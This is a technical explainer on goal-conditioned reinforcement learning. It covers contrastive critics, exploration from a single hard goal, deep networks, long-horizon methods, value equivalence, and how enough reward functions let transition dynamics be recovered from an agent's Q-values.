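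The critic is the network that rates actions. Here, training the critic for goal-reaching is the same as training it to predict future states, and it involves no reward. Real critics are only approximate, but in a small environment with a fixed policy, a perfect critic combined with p(x) would give the whole successor measure, and therefore the transition kernel for every action the policy uses.

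The critic's predictions also assume the agent will keep behaving as it did in the recorded data, when it was pursuing many different goals. A policy that picks the highest-scoring actions should do better, so the agent collects new data with the improved policy and trains the critic again. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that each round lowers the expected reward by at most 2γε/(1 − γ), provided that training discards stretches of experience whose probabilities under the intended goal and the goal reached differ by more than a fraction ε. With γ = 0.99, the bound is informative only for ε below about 0.005, since the total reward can't exceed 1. The main experiments don't use this filter because it sometimes hurt performance.

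Contrastive training was the only method in the comparison to solve the hardest robot task, moving an object from one bin to another. With camera images as input, it made progress on two tasks where hindsight replay made none. A baseline that explicitly modelled the distribution of future states did best in a maze where the goal was just a pair of coordinates.

### Values as distances

In a deterministic environment, the temporal distance log_γ V(s,g) is the number of steps on the shortest route from s to g. These distances obey the triangle inequality, so the shortest route from s to g is never longer than the shortest route that passes through another state w. Distances that obey this rule but may differ in each direction are called quasimetrics.

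Some methods build the inequality into the network, so it can't represent values that violate it. Others use it as an update rule, raising V(s,g) to the largest product V(s,w)V(w,g) over intermediate states w. In both cases, what the agent learns about short trips constrains its estimates for long ones. But these methods tend to be too optimistic in environments with random transitions. One recorded trip from C to B would make B look a single step away, even though the door leads there only 30% of the time.

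### Choosing goals to practise

Relabelled goals and positive examples both come from states the agent has visited, so the agent also needs a reason to visit new ones. One approach is to practise goals at the edge of its ability, since it learns little from goals it always reaches and gets no signal from goals it never reaches. Andrychowicz and colleagues mention self-play methods in which a task-setter proposes goals that the policy can only just reach.

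Another approach is to spread the goals evenly over the states the agent has visited. If an agent has been in one room 900 times and another 10 times, drawing goals at random from its records would make it practise reaching the first room 90 times as often as the second. Weighting each visit by one over the room's visit count makes both rooms equally likely to be chosen, so the agent returns more often to places it has rarely visited.

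Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, note that methods that choose goals automatically are complex and have been hard to scale beyond two-dimensional navigation. They gave a contrastive agent the same hard goal in every episode, such as a peg in a hole, with no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals. On each of three robot tasks, a random policy failed in all 600,000 episodes. The contrastive agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 episodes at putting a lid on a box, 9,329 at moving a block between bins, and 15,895 at inserting the peg. Before its first success, it learned to move its hand, then to push the object, and then to pick it up. Training on the single hard goal worked better than training the same algorithm on a range of easy to hard goals designed by people.

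The agent pursued a single hard goal while collecting data, but it trained on many goals. Its critic learned about all the states it visited, and its policy learned to reach those states from the recorded data. When Liu and colleagues trained the policy on the hard goal alone, performance fell. The experiment shows that a single goal can be enough to guide exploration, but not that a single reward is enough to learn from.

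The choice of algorithm mattered too. Other methods given the same single goal rarely reached it, even when they were rewarded for getting closer. Contrastive training also explored poorly when one network processed the state, action and goal together instead of computing two embeddings.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains why the two embeddings lead to exploration. After training, φ(s,a) is roughly the average of ψ(x) over the states x that follow. The score φ(s,a)·ψ(g) therefore measures how similar those states are to the goal, and the policy acts as if this similarity were a reward. At first, all states have almost the same embedding, so they all resemble the goal. A feature that all states share doesn't help the classifier, and Bastankhah and colleagues prove in a simplified setting that training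 removes the resemblance from states the agent has visited without finding the goal. Unvisited states still resemble the goal, so the agent is drawn to them. Once the agent reaches the goal, the states along its path come to resemble the goal more, and it follows that path again. A version that used tables instead of neural networks explored in the same way, so the effect seems to come from the low-rank embeddings.

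### Deeper networks

Most networks in reinforcement learning have two to five layers. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024. The agents explored simulated environments from scratch, and their score was the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that they spent near the goal:

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
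|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, easy pushing task | 308 | 762 |
| Four-legged robot, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

Scores often jumped when the network reached a particular depth. With 4 layers, the humanoid threw itself towards the goal. With 16, it walked upright, and with 256 it learned to vault over a wall in the maze.

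Depth also changed the critics. In one maze, the agent had to start by walking away from the goal. The 4-layer critic gave high values to places that were close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between. The 64-layer critic's values followed the corridor, so they encoded the layout of the maze, although a layout is much less than a full transition kernel. Deeper networks were also better at combining short trips into long ones. After training only on goals up to 3 units away, a 64-layer agent sometimes reached a goal on the far side of a maze 6 units across.

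Wang and colleagues tested whether depth improves exploration or learning by training a deep and a shallow network on data that a third network had collected. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both learners did badly when the collector was shallow. Depth therefore helped with exploration and learning, though a deep network couldn't make up for poor data.

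These gains depend on the setting. Standard Q-learning methods, with or without relabelling, didn't improve beyond 4 layers. When agents learned from fixed recordings, going from 4 to 64 layers made performance much worse in two of three tests. Deeper networks also take longer to train. Training the humanoid on open ground took 11 hours with 64 layers and 1.5 hours with 4.

### Long horizons

An agent that learns from recordings doesn't have to explore, but it has to combine parts of different recordings to reach goals that no single recording reaches from the agent's starting point. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) provides 85 datasets to test this and related abilities. The longest maze task takes about 3,000 steps, and the hardest puzzle requires 24 separate operations.

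With γ = 0.99, a reward 3,000 steps away is discounted to about 10⁻¹³ of its value, which makes good and bad actions almost impossible to tell apart. A discount factor closer to 1 reduces this problem, but overestimates still build up as bootstrapping passes them back from state to state. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) found that many algorithms levelled off far below full success even with datasets up to 1,000 times the usual size, while techniques that shortened the horizon helped substantially. These include SHARSA, a hierarchical method that divides a distant goal into nearer subgoals, and the simpler n-step update, which bootstraps from the state n recorded steps later instead of the next one.

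Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, shorten the chain of updates further with a method called DCRL. It repeatedly halves a recorded route down to single steps, then trains on the shortest pieces first. The value of a longer piece is the product of the values of its halves, since γ^(a+b) = γᵃγᵇ. For a route of 2,048 steps, 64-step updates alone need a chain of 31 estimates that each depend on the next, while repeated halving needs 5. The recorded route may not be the shortest, so DCRL also trains on goals from other recordings and favours shorter routes.

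On five of the hardest OGBench tasks, with up to a billion recorded transitions each, the success rates in per cent were:

| Task | DCRL | SHARSA | n-step updates | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, giant maze | 93 | 42 | 78 | 62 |
| Puzzle, 4 × 5 | 100 | 90 | 92 | 1 |
| Puzzle, 4 × 6 | 87 | 55 | 53 | 0 |
| Four cubes | 37 | 74 | 21 | 22 |
| Eight cubes | 5 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 64 | 55 | 49 | 17 |

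One-step updates averaged 11%. DCRL depended heavily on the order of training. When Jeon and Lee trained on the longest pieces first, success in the giant maze fell from 93% to 18%.

The cube tasks are shorter than the giant maze, yet DCRL did much worse on them, so length can't be the only source of difficulty. DCRL also assumes a deterministic environment, because when outcomes are random, the value of a route is no longer the product of the values of its halves. DCRL doesn't solve the problem of handling randomness correctly while making full use of subgoals, which Park and colleagues described as open in 2024.

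## What a single reward leaves undetermined

When C is the only goal, the door in the three-room example is worth 0.9 however often it leads to A. The best Q-values are 1 for "back" and "stay", and 0.9 for "door" and "across". Suppose someone knows these six values but not the layout of the building. The kernel has six rows of three probabilities, and each row adds up to 1, so it contains 12 free numbers. An action worth 1 must always lead to C, which determines both free numbers in three of the rows. An action worth 0.9 never leads straight to C, which determines one free number in each of the other three rows. The values leave the remaining three numbers undetermined.

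That leaves three numbers undetermined, one for each action worth 0.9. "Across" could even leave the agent where it is without changing what a perfect agent does or how much reward it gets.

The problem also occurs without any randomness. Letcher and colleagues point out that in a deterministic maze with one goal, a square d steps from the goal is worth γ^d (or γ^(d−1) if the reward for the last step isn't discounted). The Q-values show whether a move brings the agent closer to the goal, but not which square the move leads to if several squares are equally far from the goal.

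In an empty 10 × 10 grid with the goal in one corner, the 100 squares have only 19 different distances from the goal, and the ten squares on one diagonal are all nine steps away. If a move that normally ends on this diagonal teleported the agent to a different square on it, every Q-value would stay the same.

The ambiguity here comes from ties between states, and a different reward can break them. In a deterministic environment, Q(s,a) equals r(s′) + γV(s′) for the one state s′ that follows. If this sum is different for every state, the outsider can identify s′ by finding the state whose sum matches the Q-value. Letcher and colleagues prove that, for any fixed policy, almost every reward function gives each state a different sum. Adding a little random noise to the reward of each square is enough to break the ties. A single reward can therefore identify a whole kernel if the outsider knows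 that the environment is deterministic.

When transitions are random, a Q-value is an average over possible next states, so breaking ties is no longer enough to reveal where an action leads. Suppose an action is worth 1 if it leads to state X, 2 if it leads to Y and 3 if it leads to Z. A Q-value of 2 could mean that the action always leads to Y, or that it leads to X half the time and Z the other half. Adding noise to the reward changes the three values, but different transition probabilities can still produce the same average.

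### The value equivalence principle

This ambiguity can be useful to an agent that plans. If several models of the environment lead to the same plans, the agent can use whichever is easiest to learn. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a definition. A model here is a reward function together with a kernel. For a policy π and any function v that gives a number to each state, the model produces a Bellman update:

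T_π v(s) = E[ r(s,a,s′) + γ v(s′) ]

where the action a comes from the policy and the next state s′ from the model's kernel. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if they produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

Each function tests the model. A function that is 1 in room A and 0 elsewhere tests the probability of landing in A. A function that gives A and B the same number, as the values for goal C do, won't reveal an error in how the model divides the door's outcomes between A and B.

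Adding a policy or a function can only shrink the set of equivalent models, and the true model always remains in it. A new function can rule out more models only if it is linearly independent of the functions already tested. For example, if two models agree on the averages of v and w, they must also agree on the average of 2v + 3w, so testing that combination rules out no further models. There can be at most as many linearly independent functions as there are states.

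Policies matter because a policy that never takes an action provides no test of it. One policy for each action, such as "always take the door", is enough to cover all policies. Grimm and colleagues show that when the reward is known, m independent policies and k independent functions leave a set of kernels whose dimension is at most

|S| ( |S||A| − mk )

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. When m = |A| and k = |S|, the dimension is 0 and only the true kernel is left. If m is smaller than |A|, no number of functions can make up for the untested actions.

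With three rooms and both actions covered, the bound is 12 for one function, 6 for two and 0 for three. The bound is conservative because it does not account for probabilities adding up to 1, which has the same effect as an extra function. Two suitable functions are therefore enough, and the values for goals C and A are two such functions.

### Why a wrong model can be good enough

Grimm and colleagues wanted agents to learn much less than the true transition kernel. Model-based agents usually fit their models by maximum likelihood, which chooses the probabilities that make the recorded transitions most likely. If the model is too simple to be right about everything, maximum likelihood spreads the errors without regard to what the agent needs.

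Their proof uses a model with one adjustable number per state, the probability of staying there. The model divides the remaining probability equally among all other states. Suppose there are three states, and planning only requires the probability of reaching the goal:

| | Stay | Goal | Other state |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
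| Value-equivalent model | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Maximum likelihood accurately estimates the probability of staying but gets the probability of reaching the goal wrong. The value-equivalent model sacrifices accuracy on the other two numbers to get the probability of reaching the goal right.

Grimm and colleagues had agents learn models of limited complexity from random behaviour and then plan with them. In a four-room grid-world and a simple game called Catch, value-equivalent models led to better policies than maximum-likelihood models in every comparison, and the advantage was greatest when the limits on complexity were tightest. Value-equivalent models also did better at balancing a pole on a moving cart, where the models were neural networks.

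With enough functions, the definition still requires the model to be right about everything, including details that never affect the reward. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) therefore replaced the arbitrary functions with value functions. A model is proper value equivalent if every policy in the chosen set has the same values in the model as in the real environment.

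Suppose the building has 20 lamps that flicker at random and affect neither movement nor reward. A full description now has 3 × 2²⁰ states, about three million. But if the policies in the set ignore the lamps, a model can treat every lamp as always off and still give the right values. An agent with limited capacity can then use it to model the three rooms.

More than one model of an environment may give the correct value for every possible policy under a single reward. Grimm and colleagues found such a model for a four-room grid-world. In their model the agent often moved diagonally, which the real environment doesn't allow.

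An agent can safely plan with any model that gives the right values for all deterministic policies. One of these policies is always optimal, and they rank the same in the model as in the environment, so the best policy in the model is also the best in the environment. If the model's value for even one of them may be wrong, this guarantee can fail, because that policy might be the best one and the model might undervalue it.

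The theory also helps explain MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays chess, Go and Atari games by planning with a learned model. MuZero trains its model to predict rewards and values, without requiring it to predict the next screen. Under a smoothness assumption, Grimm and colleagues prove that reducing a simplified version of MuZero's training loss also reduces a bound on the model's error for the current policy's values. They also trained the model on the values of earlier policies, which gave a small but significant improvement in the median score across 57 Atari games.

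These results weaken the argument that a capable agent must have an accurate model of its environment. For a single reward, an agent can plan perfectly with a model that is wrong about much of the transition kernel, and an outsider who reconstructs the environment from the agent's values may also recover the wrong model.

### How much an optimal policy reveals

A policy usually contains less information than Q-values, since it shows which action is best but not by how much. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) worked out how much an optimal policy reveals about the transition kernel.

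Harwood and colleagues consider an environment with n states and m actions, and an observer who initially treats all possible transition kernels as equally likely. The observer then learns which deterministic policy is optimal for a particular reward function that depends only on the state and differs between at least two states. They prove that the observer gains exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the kernel from this policy, where each bit halves the volume of kernels that remain possible.

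A deterministic policy picks one of m actions in each of n states, so there are mⁿ such policies. The proof shows that they divide the space of kernels into equal parts:

1. *Almost every kernel has only one optimal policy.* The difference in value between two policies is a smooth (real analytic) function of the transition probabilities. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. It can't be zero everywhere, because there is a kernel in which one policy does better. In that kernel, every action leads to a random state, except that in one state where the policies differ, the better policy's action leads straight to the highest reward.
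2. *Each policy is optimal for an equal volume of kernels.* Take any two policies. Wherever they choose different actions, swap the transition probabilities of those two actions. One policy now moves through the new environment exactly as the other moved through the old one. If the other policy was optimal before the swap, this one is optimal after it. Swapping probabilities doesn't change volume, so the two policies are optimal for equally large sets of kernels.
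3. *Learning the optimal policy leaves one part out of mⁿ.* The information gained is log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits.

With 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to 20 × 2.32, or about 46 bits. The kernel has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free parameters. Each is a real number, which would take infinitely many bits to specify exactly, and even one bit each would take 1,900 bits.

There are only 5²⁰ deterministic policies of this size, so none could carry more than 46 bits. An optimal policy is therefore as informative as its size allows. A more detailed reward function doesn't add information, since a reward that is different in every state yields the same 46 bits as an indicator goal. Optimal policies for ten rewards could together carry up to ten times as much, though some of their information may overlap.

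The result holds whether the agent maximises discounted reward, average reward over time or, with minor conditions, total reward over a fixed number of steps. It doesn't cover random, memory-based or suboptimal policies. It also depends on the observer's initial beliefs. Harwood and colleagues extend it to any initial beliefs that treat the actions symmetrically, but environments that people design often have a structure that these beliefs almost rule out. In the empty grid, for example, two moves are often equally good, so many policies are optimal, but such ties have probability zero under the uniform prior. The 46 bits are therefore an average over mostly unstructured environments, and the policy for a particular game or robot may reveal more or less.

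### More policies and discount factors

Values depend on the policy and the discount factor as well as the reward, so an outsider with only one reward might learn more about the environment by looking at the values for other policies or discount factors.

In the three-room example, varying the policy lets the outsider work out the door's probabilities. Suppose the goal is C, and a suboptimal policy takes "back" from A but "across" from B. Room A is still worth 1, but B is worth only 0.9. Because the two rooms differ in value, the door's value depends on how often it leads to each. The door is worth 0.9 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.873 under this policy, and would be worth 0.855 if it led to A half the time. Changing the discount factor while keeping the best policy doesn't help, because the door is then worth γ however often it leads to A.

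Letcher and colleagues prove that varying the policy doesn't always identify the kernel either. For any number of states from four upwards, there are environments in which no single reward function is enough, even if the outsider has exact Q-values for every policy and every discount factor.

Their construction is like a hall with a chute that leads to three rooms, none of which the agent can ever leave. Suppose the hall pays nothing and the rooms pay 0, 1 and 2 per step, for ever. Here are three possible kernels for the chute:

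| Kernel | Back to the hall | Room paying 0 | Room paying 1 | Room paying 2 | Average reward on the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| II | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| III | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

All three rows give the same Q-values. Once the agent is in a room, its policy makes no difference, and its return is the room's reward divided by 1 − γ, counting the reward on arrival. Changing γ multiplies the values of all three rooms by the same factor. The value of the chute therefore depends only on the chance of returning to the hall and the average reward, which are the same in every row. Even if an agent had perfect values for this reward, under any policy and over any horizon, they would be consistent with either a 10% or a 30% chance of ending up in the worst room.

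Choosing different rewards for the rooms doesn't solve the problem. If the rooms pay r₂, r₃ and r₄, the outsider can't detect a change in their probabilities proportional to

(r₃ − r₄, r₄ − r₂, r₂ − r₃)

These changes leave the average reward the same, and they add up to zero, so the probabilities still sum to 1. In the table, the formula gives (−1, 2, −1), and adding a tenth of this change to kernel I gives kernel II. If all three rooms give the same reward, any shift of probability among them leaves the average unchanged. Random noise in the reward was enough to identify a deterministic maze, but here it only changes which kernels can't be told apart.

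The value equivalence principle explains why more policies don't help here. Identifying a kernel with four states takes four independent functions, one of which comes from the fact that probabilities add up to 1. Every value function in this environment, whatever the policy or discount factor, is a combination of the same two functions. One is 1 in the hall and 0 in the rooms, and the other is 0 in the hall and equal to the reward in each room. The outsider therefore has only three of the four functions needed, however many policies they examine.

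Any task that can end in several ways has something similar to states the agent can't leave. After a game is over, no policy can make one ending more valuable than another, so only a difference in reward can distinguish the endings. In the chute example, a second reward that is 1 in the first room and 0 elsewhere provides the missing function. Its average on the next step is 0.2 for kernel I, 0.1 for kernel II and 0.3 for kernel III.

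## How enough rewards fix the dynamics through values

A second reward was enough to distinguish the three versions of the chute because it gave the outsider one more equation. Letcher and colleagues generalize this by holding the agent's Q-values fixed, treating the transition probabilities as the unknowns, and working out how many rewards are needed to solve for them.

### One equation per goal

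Take a state s and an action a. The unknowns are the probabilities P(s′|s,a), one for each possible next state. For each goal g, let

M(s′,g) = r(s′,g) + γV(s′,g)

be the worth of arriving in s′, with no γ term if the episode ends there. An outsider who knows the agent's Q-values, policy, reward functions and discount factor can calculate all of these numbers. The Bellman equation then becomes

Q(s,a,g) = Σ P(s′|s,a) M(s′,g), summing over s′

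This is a linear equation in the unknown probabilities, and each goal supplies one. Stacked together, the equations read

M P(s,a) = Q(s,a)

where M is a matrix with a row for each goal and a column for each next state, and Q(s,a) lists the action's Q-values for all the goals. The same matrix serves every state and action, and only the right-hand side changes. For the door in room C, the equations contain these numbers:

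| Goal | Worth of arriving in A | in B | in C | Q-value of the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.873 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.837 | 0.93 |

Because the probabilities add up to 1, the equation for goal C simplifies to 0.9 + 0.1 P(C) = 0.9, so P(C) = 0 and the door never leads back to C. If p is the probability of A, the equation for goal A then reduces to p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.97, so p = 0.7 as before. The equation for goal B only confirms this answer, since 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.93.

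The solution is sensitive to errors in the learned value. If the agent had learned 0.98 instead of 0.97, the same calculation would give p = 0.8. An error of 0.01 in the value becomes an error of 0.1 in the probability because arriving in A is worth only 0.1 more than arriving in B. With γ = 0.99, that difference would be only 0.01, and the same error in the value would give an impossible probability of 1.7.

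An outsider could instead solve all three equations without requiring the probabilities to add up to 1. With the faulty 0.98, this gives 0.770 for A, 0.258 for B and −0.026 for C. This solution satisfies the Bellman equation, but the negative value for C cannot be a probability. Letcher and colleagues call such a solution a pseudo-world model.

### Earlier results

Other researchers had already recovered dynamics from values in narrower settings. If an agent follows one fixed policy and has an indicator goal for every state, M is the successor measure with its rows and columns swapped, and work from 2020 and 2021 had noted that this matrix is invertible. In an earlier draft, Letcher and colleagues also describe a theorem from Alexander Turner's 2022 thesis that the optimal state values for one indicator goal per state determine a deterministic environment, up to a relabelling of its states.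 The result fails when transitions are random, because state values don't give the value of each action.

Jacob Adamczyk's *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (2025) uses Q-values, but for a single reward and a deterministic environment. If the reward depends on the current state and action, the Bellman equation rearranges to

V(s′) = (Q(s,a) − r(s,a)) / γ

The next state must be the one with this value. This works for the values of any policy, good or bad, as long as no two states have the same value.

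### How many goals are enough

The theorems of Letcher and colleagues cover random transitions, several goals, and policies that change with the goal. Many of them apply to "generic" rewards, meaning rewards without special coincidences. Rewards drawn at random for each state from a continuous range are generic with probability 1. But indicator goals often produce coincidences, such as the tie between A and B when the goal is C.

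| Environment | Goals that are enough | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Finite, deterministic | 1 | generic reward |
| Finite, at most N known outcomes per action | N − 1 | generic rewards |
| Finite, at most N unknown outcomes per action | 2N − 1 | generic rewards |
| Finite, any transitions | as many as there are states | generic rewards, or rewards that span the state space |
| Continuous, deterministic | indicator goals covering the whole space | episodes end on arrival |
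| Continuous, deterministic, d dimensions | 2d + 1 smooth bumps | one policy for all goals, very smooth values |
| Continuous, random | smooth bumps centred throughout any small region, or indicator goals covering the whole space | one policy for all goals |

The number 2N − 1 comes from comparing two candidate rows of the kernel. If each row gives positive probability to at most N states, the two can differ on at most 2N states. Ruling out a difference therefore takes 2N independent equations. One is that probabilities add up to 1, and the rewards supply the other 2N − 1. If every move has at most three outcomes, five generic rewards are enough, even in a building with a million rooms.

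Rewards span the state space if weighted sums of them can produce any reward function. One indicator goal per state has this property, but it doesn't quite guarantee a solution. Each row of M comes from the policy for a different goal, and the rows can happen to be linearly dependent. Letcher and colleagues give an example with three states, 0, 1 and 2, in which each action takes the agent straight to a chosen state. When its goal is state 1, the agent goes there from state 0 but stays put in state 2, and it makes the mirror-image mistake when its goal is state 2. At γ = 1/√2, or about 0.707, M has no inverse. (The only change that M fails to detect also alters the total probability, so an outsider who uses the sum-to-one rule can still recover the kernel.)

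Such failures are rare. With as many goals as states, the determinant of M is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. At γ = 0, M contains only the rewards, and its determinant is nonzero because the rewards span the state space. The numerator therefore has finitely many roots, so for a fixed policy, M can fail to be invertible at only finitely many discount factors. Similar arguments show that M is invertible for almost every policy and almost every kernel, and the result extends to optimal policies.

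In a continuous deterministic environment, the outsider only has to tell any two possible next states x and y apart. If indicator goals cover the whole space, one goal's target region includes x but not y. For that goal, arriving in x is worth 1, while arriving in y is worth at most γ because the agent needs at least one more step to reach the target.

Smooth bumps need much less coverage because their reward never falls quite to zero. If two kernels agree on the average reward for every bump centred in some small region, a theorem about analytic functions implies that they agree for bumps centred anywhere. This guarantee is much weaker in practice, because a Gaussian bump's reward is only about 0.000004 at five standard deviations from its centre, and an agent's values would have to be extremely precise to carry information about such distant states.

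### How errors in the values affect the kernel

In a finite deterministic environment, each action leads to one state, so its list of Q-values should match one column of M. The outsider picks the closest column. Let Δ be the smallest distance between any two columns, adding up the differences over all goals, and let m be the number of actions. If the errors in every action's Q-values add up to less than

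Δ / (2(1 + γm))

over the goals, the closest column is always the right one and the recovered kernel is exact. The factor 1 + γm appears because the errors enter the calculation twice, once in Q(s,a) and once in M, which the outsider builds from the same Q-values. Once the errors reach Δ/2, there are environments in which no method can succeed.

The information from a single reward is therefore sensitive to small errors. With 68 states and one goal, M has 68 numbers, and the closest two differ by at most 1/67 of the full range. With four actions and γ = 0.99, the guarantee then requires every Q-value to be accurate to within about 0.15% of that range.

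When transitions are random, the error grows gradually instead. If ε is the largest total error in any action's Q-values, again added over the goals, the errors in the recovered row add up to at most

‖M⁺‖ (1 + γm) ε

Here M⁺ is the inverse of M, or its closest substitute if M isn't square, and ‖M⁺‖ measures how much M⁺ can magnify an error. For the three rooms with the faulty 0.98, the bound is 0.38. The actual errors are 0.070, 0.042 and 0.026, which add up to about 0.14.

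The bound is much better for an agent that behaves the same way whatever the goal and has an indicator goal for every state. It becomes 4ε/(1 − 2ε) for ε below 0.5 and does not depend on how similar the rooms are in value. But ε is still the sum of the errors over all the goals. With 1,000 goals and an average error of 0.001 per goal, ε is 1 and the bound no longer applies.

### P-learning

Solving the equations directly requires a list of all states. For larger or continuous environments, Letcher and colleagues train a model of the environment to fit the agent's Q-values, a method they call P-learning:

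1. Pick a goal g, a state s and an action a at random.
2. Generate a next state s′ from the current model.
3. Calculate r(s′,g) + γV(s′,g) from the agent's values, and compare it with Q(s,a,g).
4. Adjust the model to reduce the average difference.

Q-learning adjusts the values to fit the environment, and P-learning adjusts a model of the environment to fit the values. P-learning never interacts with the real environment. Its targets, the Q-values, stay fixed throughout, so it avoids the instability of bootstrapping.

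For a table of probabilities and a small enough step size, Letcher and colleagues prove that P-learning converges to

P∞ = M⁺Q(s,a) + (I − M⁺M)P₀

where P₀ is the initial guess. The first term contains everything that the Q-values determine. The second keeps whatever they leave open from the initial guess, and it vanishes when M has as many independent rows as there are states.

Suppose the only goal is C and the initial guess for the door is 1/3 for each room. The method ends at 0.322 for A, 0.322 for B and 0.321 for C. These numbers fit the equation for goal C exactly but add up to 0.96. A version that forces the results to be valid probabilities ends at 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The 0 comes from the Q-values, but the even split between A and B comes from the initial guess.

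### Experiments

Letcher and colleagues trained their agents with PQN, a form of deep Q-learning that runs many copies of the environment in parallel. They then extracted a model from each agent and used it to plan for tasks the agent had never practised.

| Environment | Training goals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FourRooms, deterministic | 1 | exact kernel, optimal plans |
| FourRooms, windy | 4 | plans within about 1% of optimal |
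| FourRooms, teleporting | 20 | plans within about 0.1% of optimal |
| Reacher | 4 | model error 0.00012, value error 0.57 |
| MountainCar | 4 | model error 0.0067 |

FourRooms is a grid with 68 open cells. In the windy version, half of all moves go as intended and the rest veer to one side. In the teleporting version, four special cells send the agent to a random place in the opposite room. In the unseen tasks, the agent had to reach a cell while avoiding one or more forbidden cells.

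The teleporting version uses 20 goals, far fewer than the 68 the general theorem requires and fewer than the 31 generic rewards that would be needed if each action had up to 16 unknown outcomes. But most cells don't teleport, so most of the kernel is much easier to recover. One of the two test tasks also forbade all four teleporting cells, so a plan for that task can be optimal even if the model is wrong about where those cells lead.

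In a less favourable result from the earlier draft, Letcher and colleagues trained an agent on a deterministic grid, which their poster, *Extracting World Models From Q-values*, describes as four rooms with 68 states. The extracted model was perfect with 40 goals, but with 35 it led to a needlessly long route, and with 30 to a dangerous one. So a handful of goals isn't always enough to recover a near-perfect model, even in an environment without randomness.

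Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints. Its state consists of two angles and two speeds, but all four training goals were fingertip positions. Letcher and colleagues planned in the extracted model for three new goals: stretching the arm out fully in one direction, setting the joints to particular angles, and turning them at particular speeds. The plans were close to optimal for all three, even though no training reward had depended directly on speed.

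An arm already moving towards its target will arrive sooner than an arm in the same position moving away, so it has a higher value. A state's value therefore depends on velocity even when the reward doesn't. Four goals give four equations in four unknowns, which is usually enough to identify the next state among nearby candidates, although distant states may also fit the equations.

In MountainCar, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up speed. The state consists only of the car's position and velocity. Models extracted from an agent with position goals again produced good plans for new tasks, such as reaching the top of the hill without exceeding a speed limit.

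Letcher and colleagues also trained Reacher agents with 42 network sizes, ten times per size. Agents that earned more reward yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. The linear correlation was −0.82, so the ranking was nearly perfect but the relationship wasn't a straight line.

### How poor values can yield an accurate model

The Reacher agent's values were far from correct, with a normalised error of 0.57, yet the model extracted from them was very accurate. The proof of the error bound helps explain why. When M has enough independent rows, the error in a recovered row is exactly

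M⁺ ( Q(s,a) − M P(s,a) )

where P is the true kernel and the other quantities come from the agent. The bracket is the Bellman error, the amount by which the agent's values for one state disagree with its values for the states that follow. It can be small even when all the values are wrong.

Suppose an agent in a long corridor underestimates every value by 30%. With γ = 0.9, the best move from a cell ten steps from the goal has a true Q-value of 0.387, which the agent estimates as 0.271. Arriving nine steps from the goal is also worth 0.387, and the agent estimates that as 0.271 too. Because the two estimates match, the outsider correctly concludes that the move leads one step closer. The method fails only for the last step, because the agent estimates its value as 0.7 while the outsider knows that reaching the goal is worth 1.

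Training with bootstrapping reduces the Bellman error directly, while correct values may take much longer to spread back from the goal. This helps explain how poor values can yield a good model. But the formula also contains M⁺, which can turn a small Bellman error into a large error in the kernel.

### What the extraction method contributes

Some of the accuracy may come from the extraction method. In the deterministic FourRooms experiment, Letcher and colleagues subtracted a different random number from the reward for each cell. The outsider knows these numbers, so they act as labels for the cells. If γ were 0, each Q-value would be the labelled reward of the next cell, and the outsider could look up where every action leads. The experiment confirms the theorem, but it provides little evidence about agents trained with ordinary indicator goals.

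For the windy version, the researchers restricted the extracted kernel to the agent's current cell and its four neighbours. That leaves five unknown probabilities instead of 68, and four generic goals are enough to determine them. The restriction supplies information about the grid's layout but not about the wind's strength. The agents also trained with hindsight relabelling, which biases values when outcomes are random, so the good plans show that the method tolerates some bias.

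In Reacher and MountainCar, the extracted model is a network that predicts the change from the current state. It starts out predicting almost no change, which is already a good guess because little happens in one time step. Letcher and colleagues don't say how they normalised their errors. If they divided by the variance of the state, a model in which the car never moves would have an error of about 0.006 for position, slightly lower than the 0.0067 they report for MountainCar. The earlier draft gives an error of 0.00013 without normalisation, for an agent with five smooth goals. If that is in the environment's own units, the model with a motionless car would have an error of about 0.0008, so the extraction did recover some of the movement.

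The plans are stronger evidence than the error scores, because a planner cannot find a route to the top of a hill using a model that predicts no movement.

A comparison of two MountainCar agents, one trained on position goals and the other on velocity goals, is harder to interpret. The models extracted from them were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues interpret this as evidence that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. But independent errors would have put the models further from each other than from the true dynamics, so their nearly identical errors suggest a common cause. That cause could be the way both agents learned or the extraction method, which used the same kind of network and the same starting guess both times.

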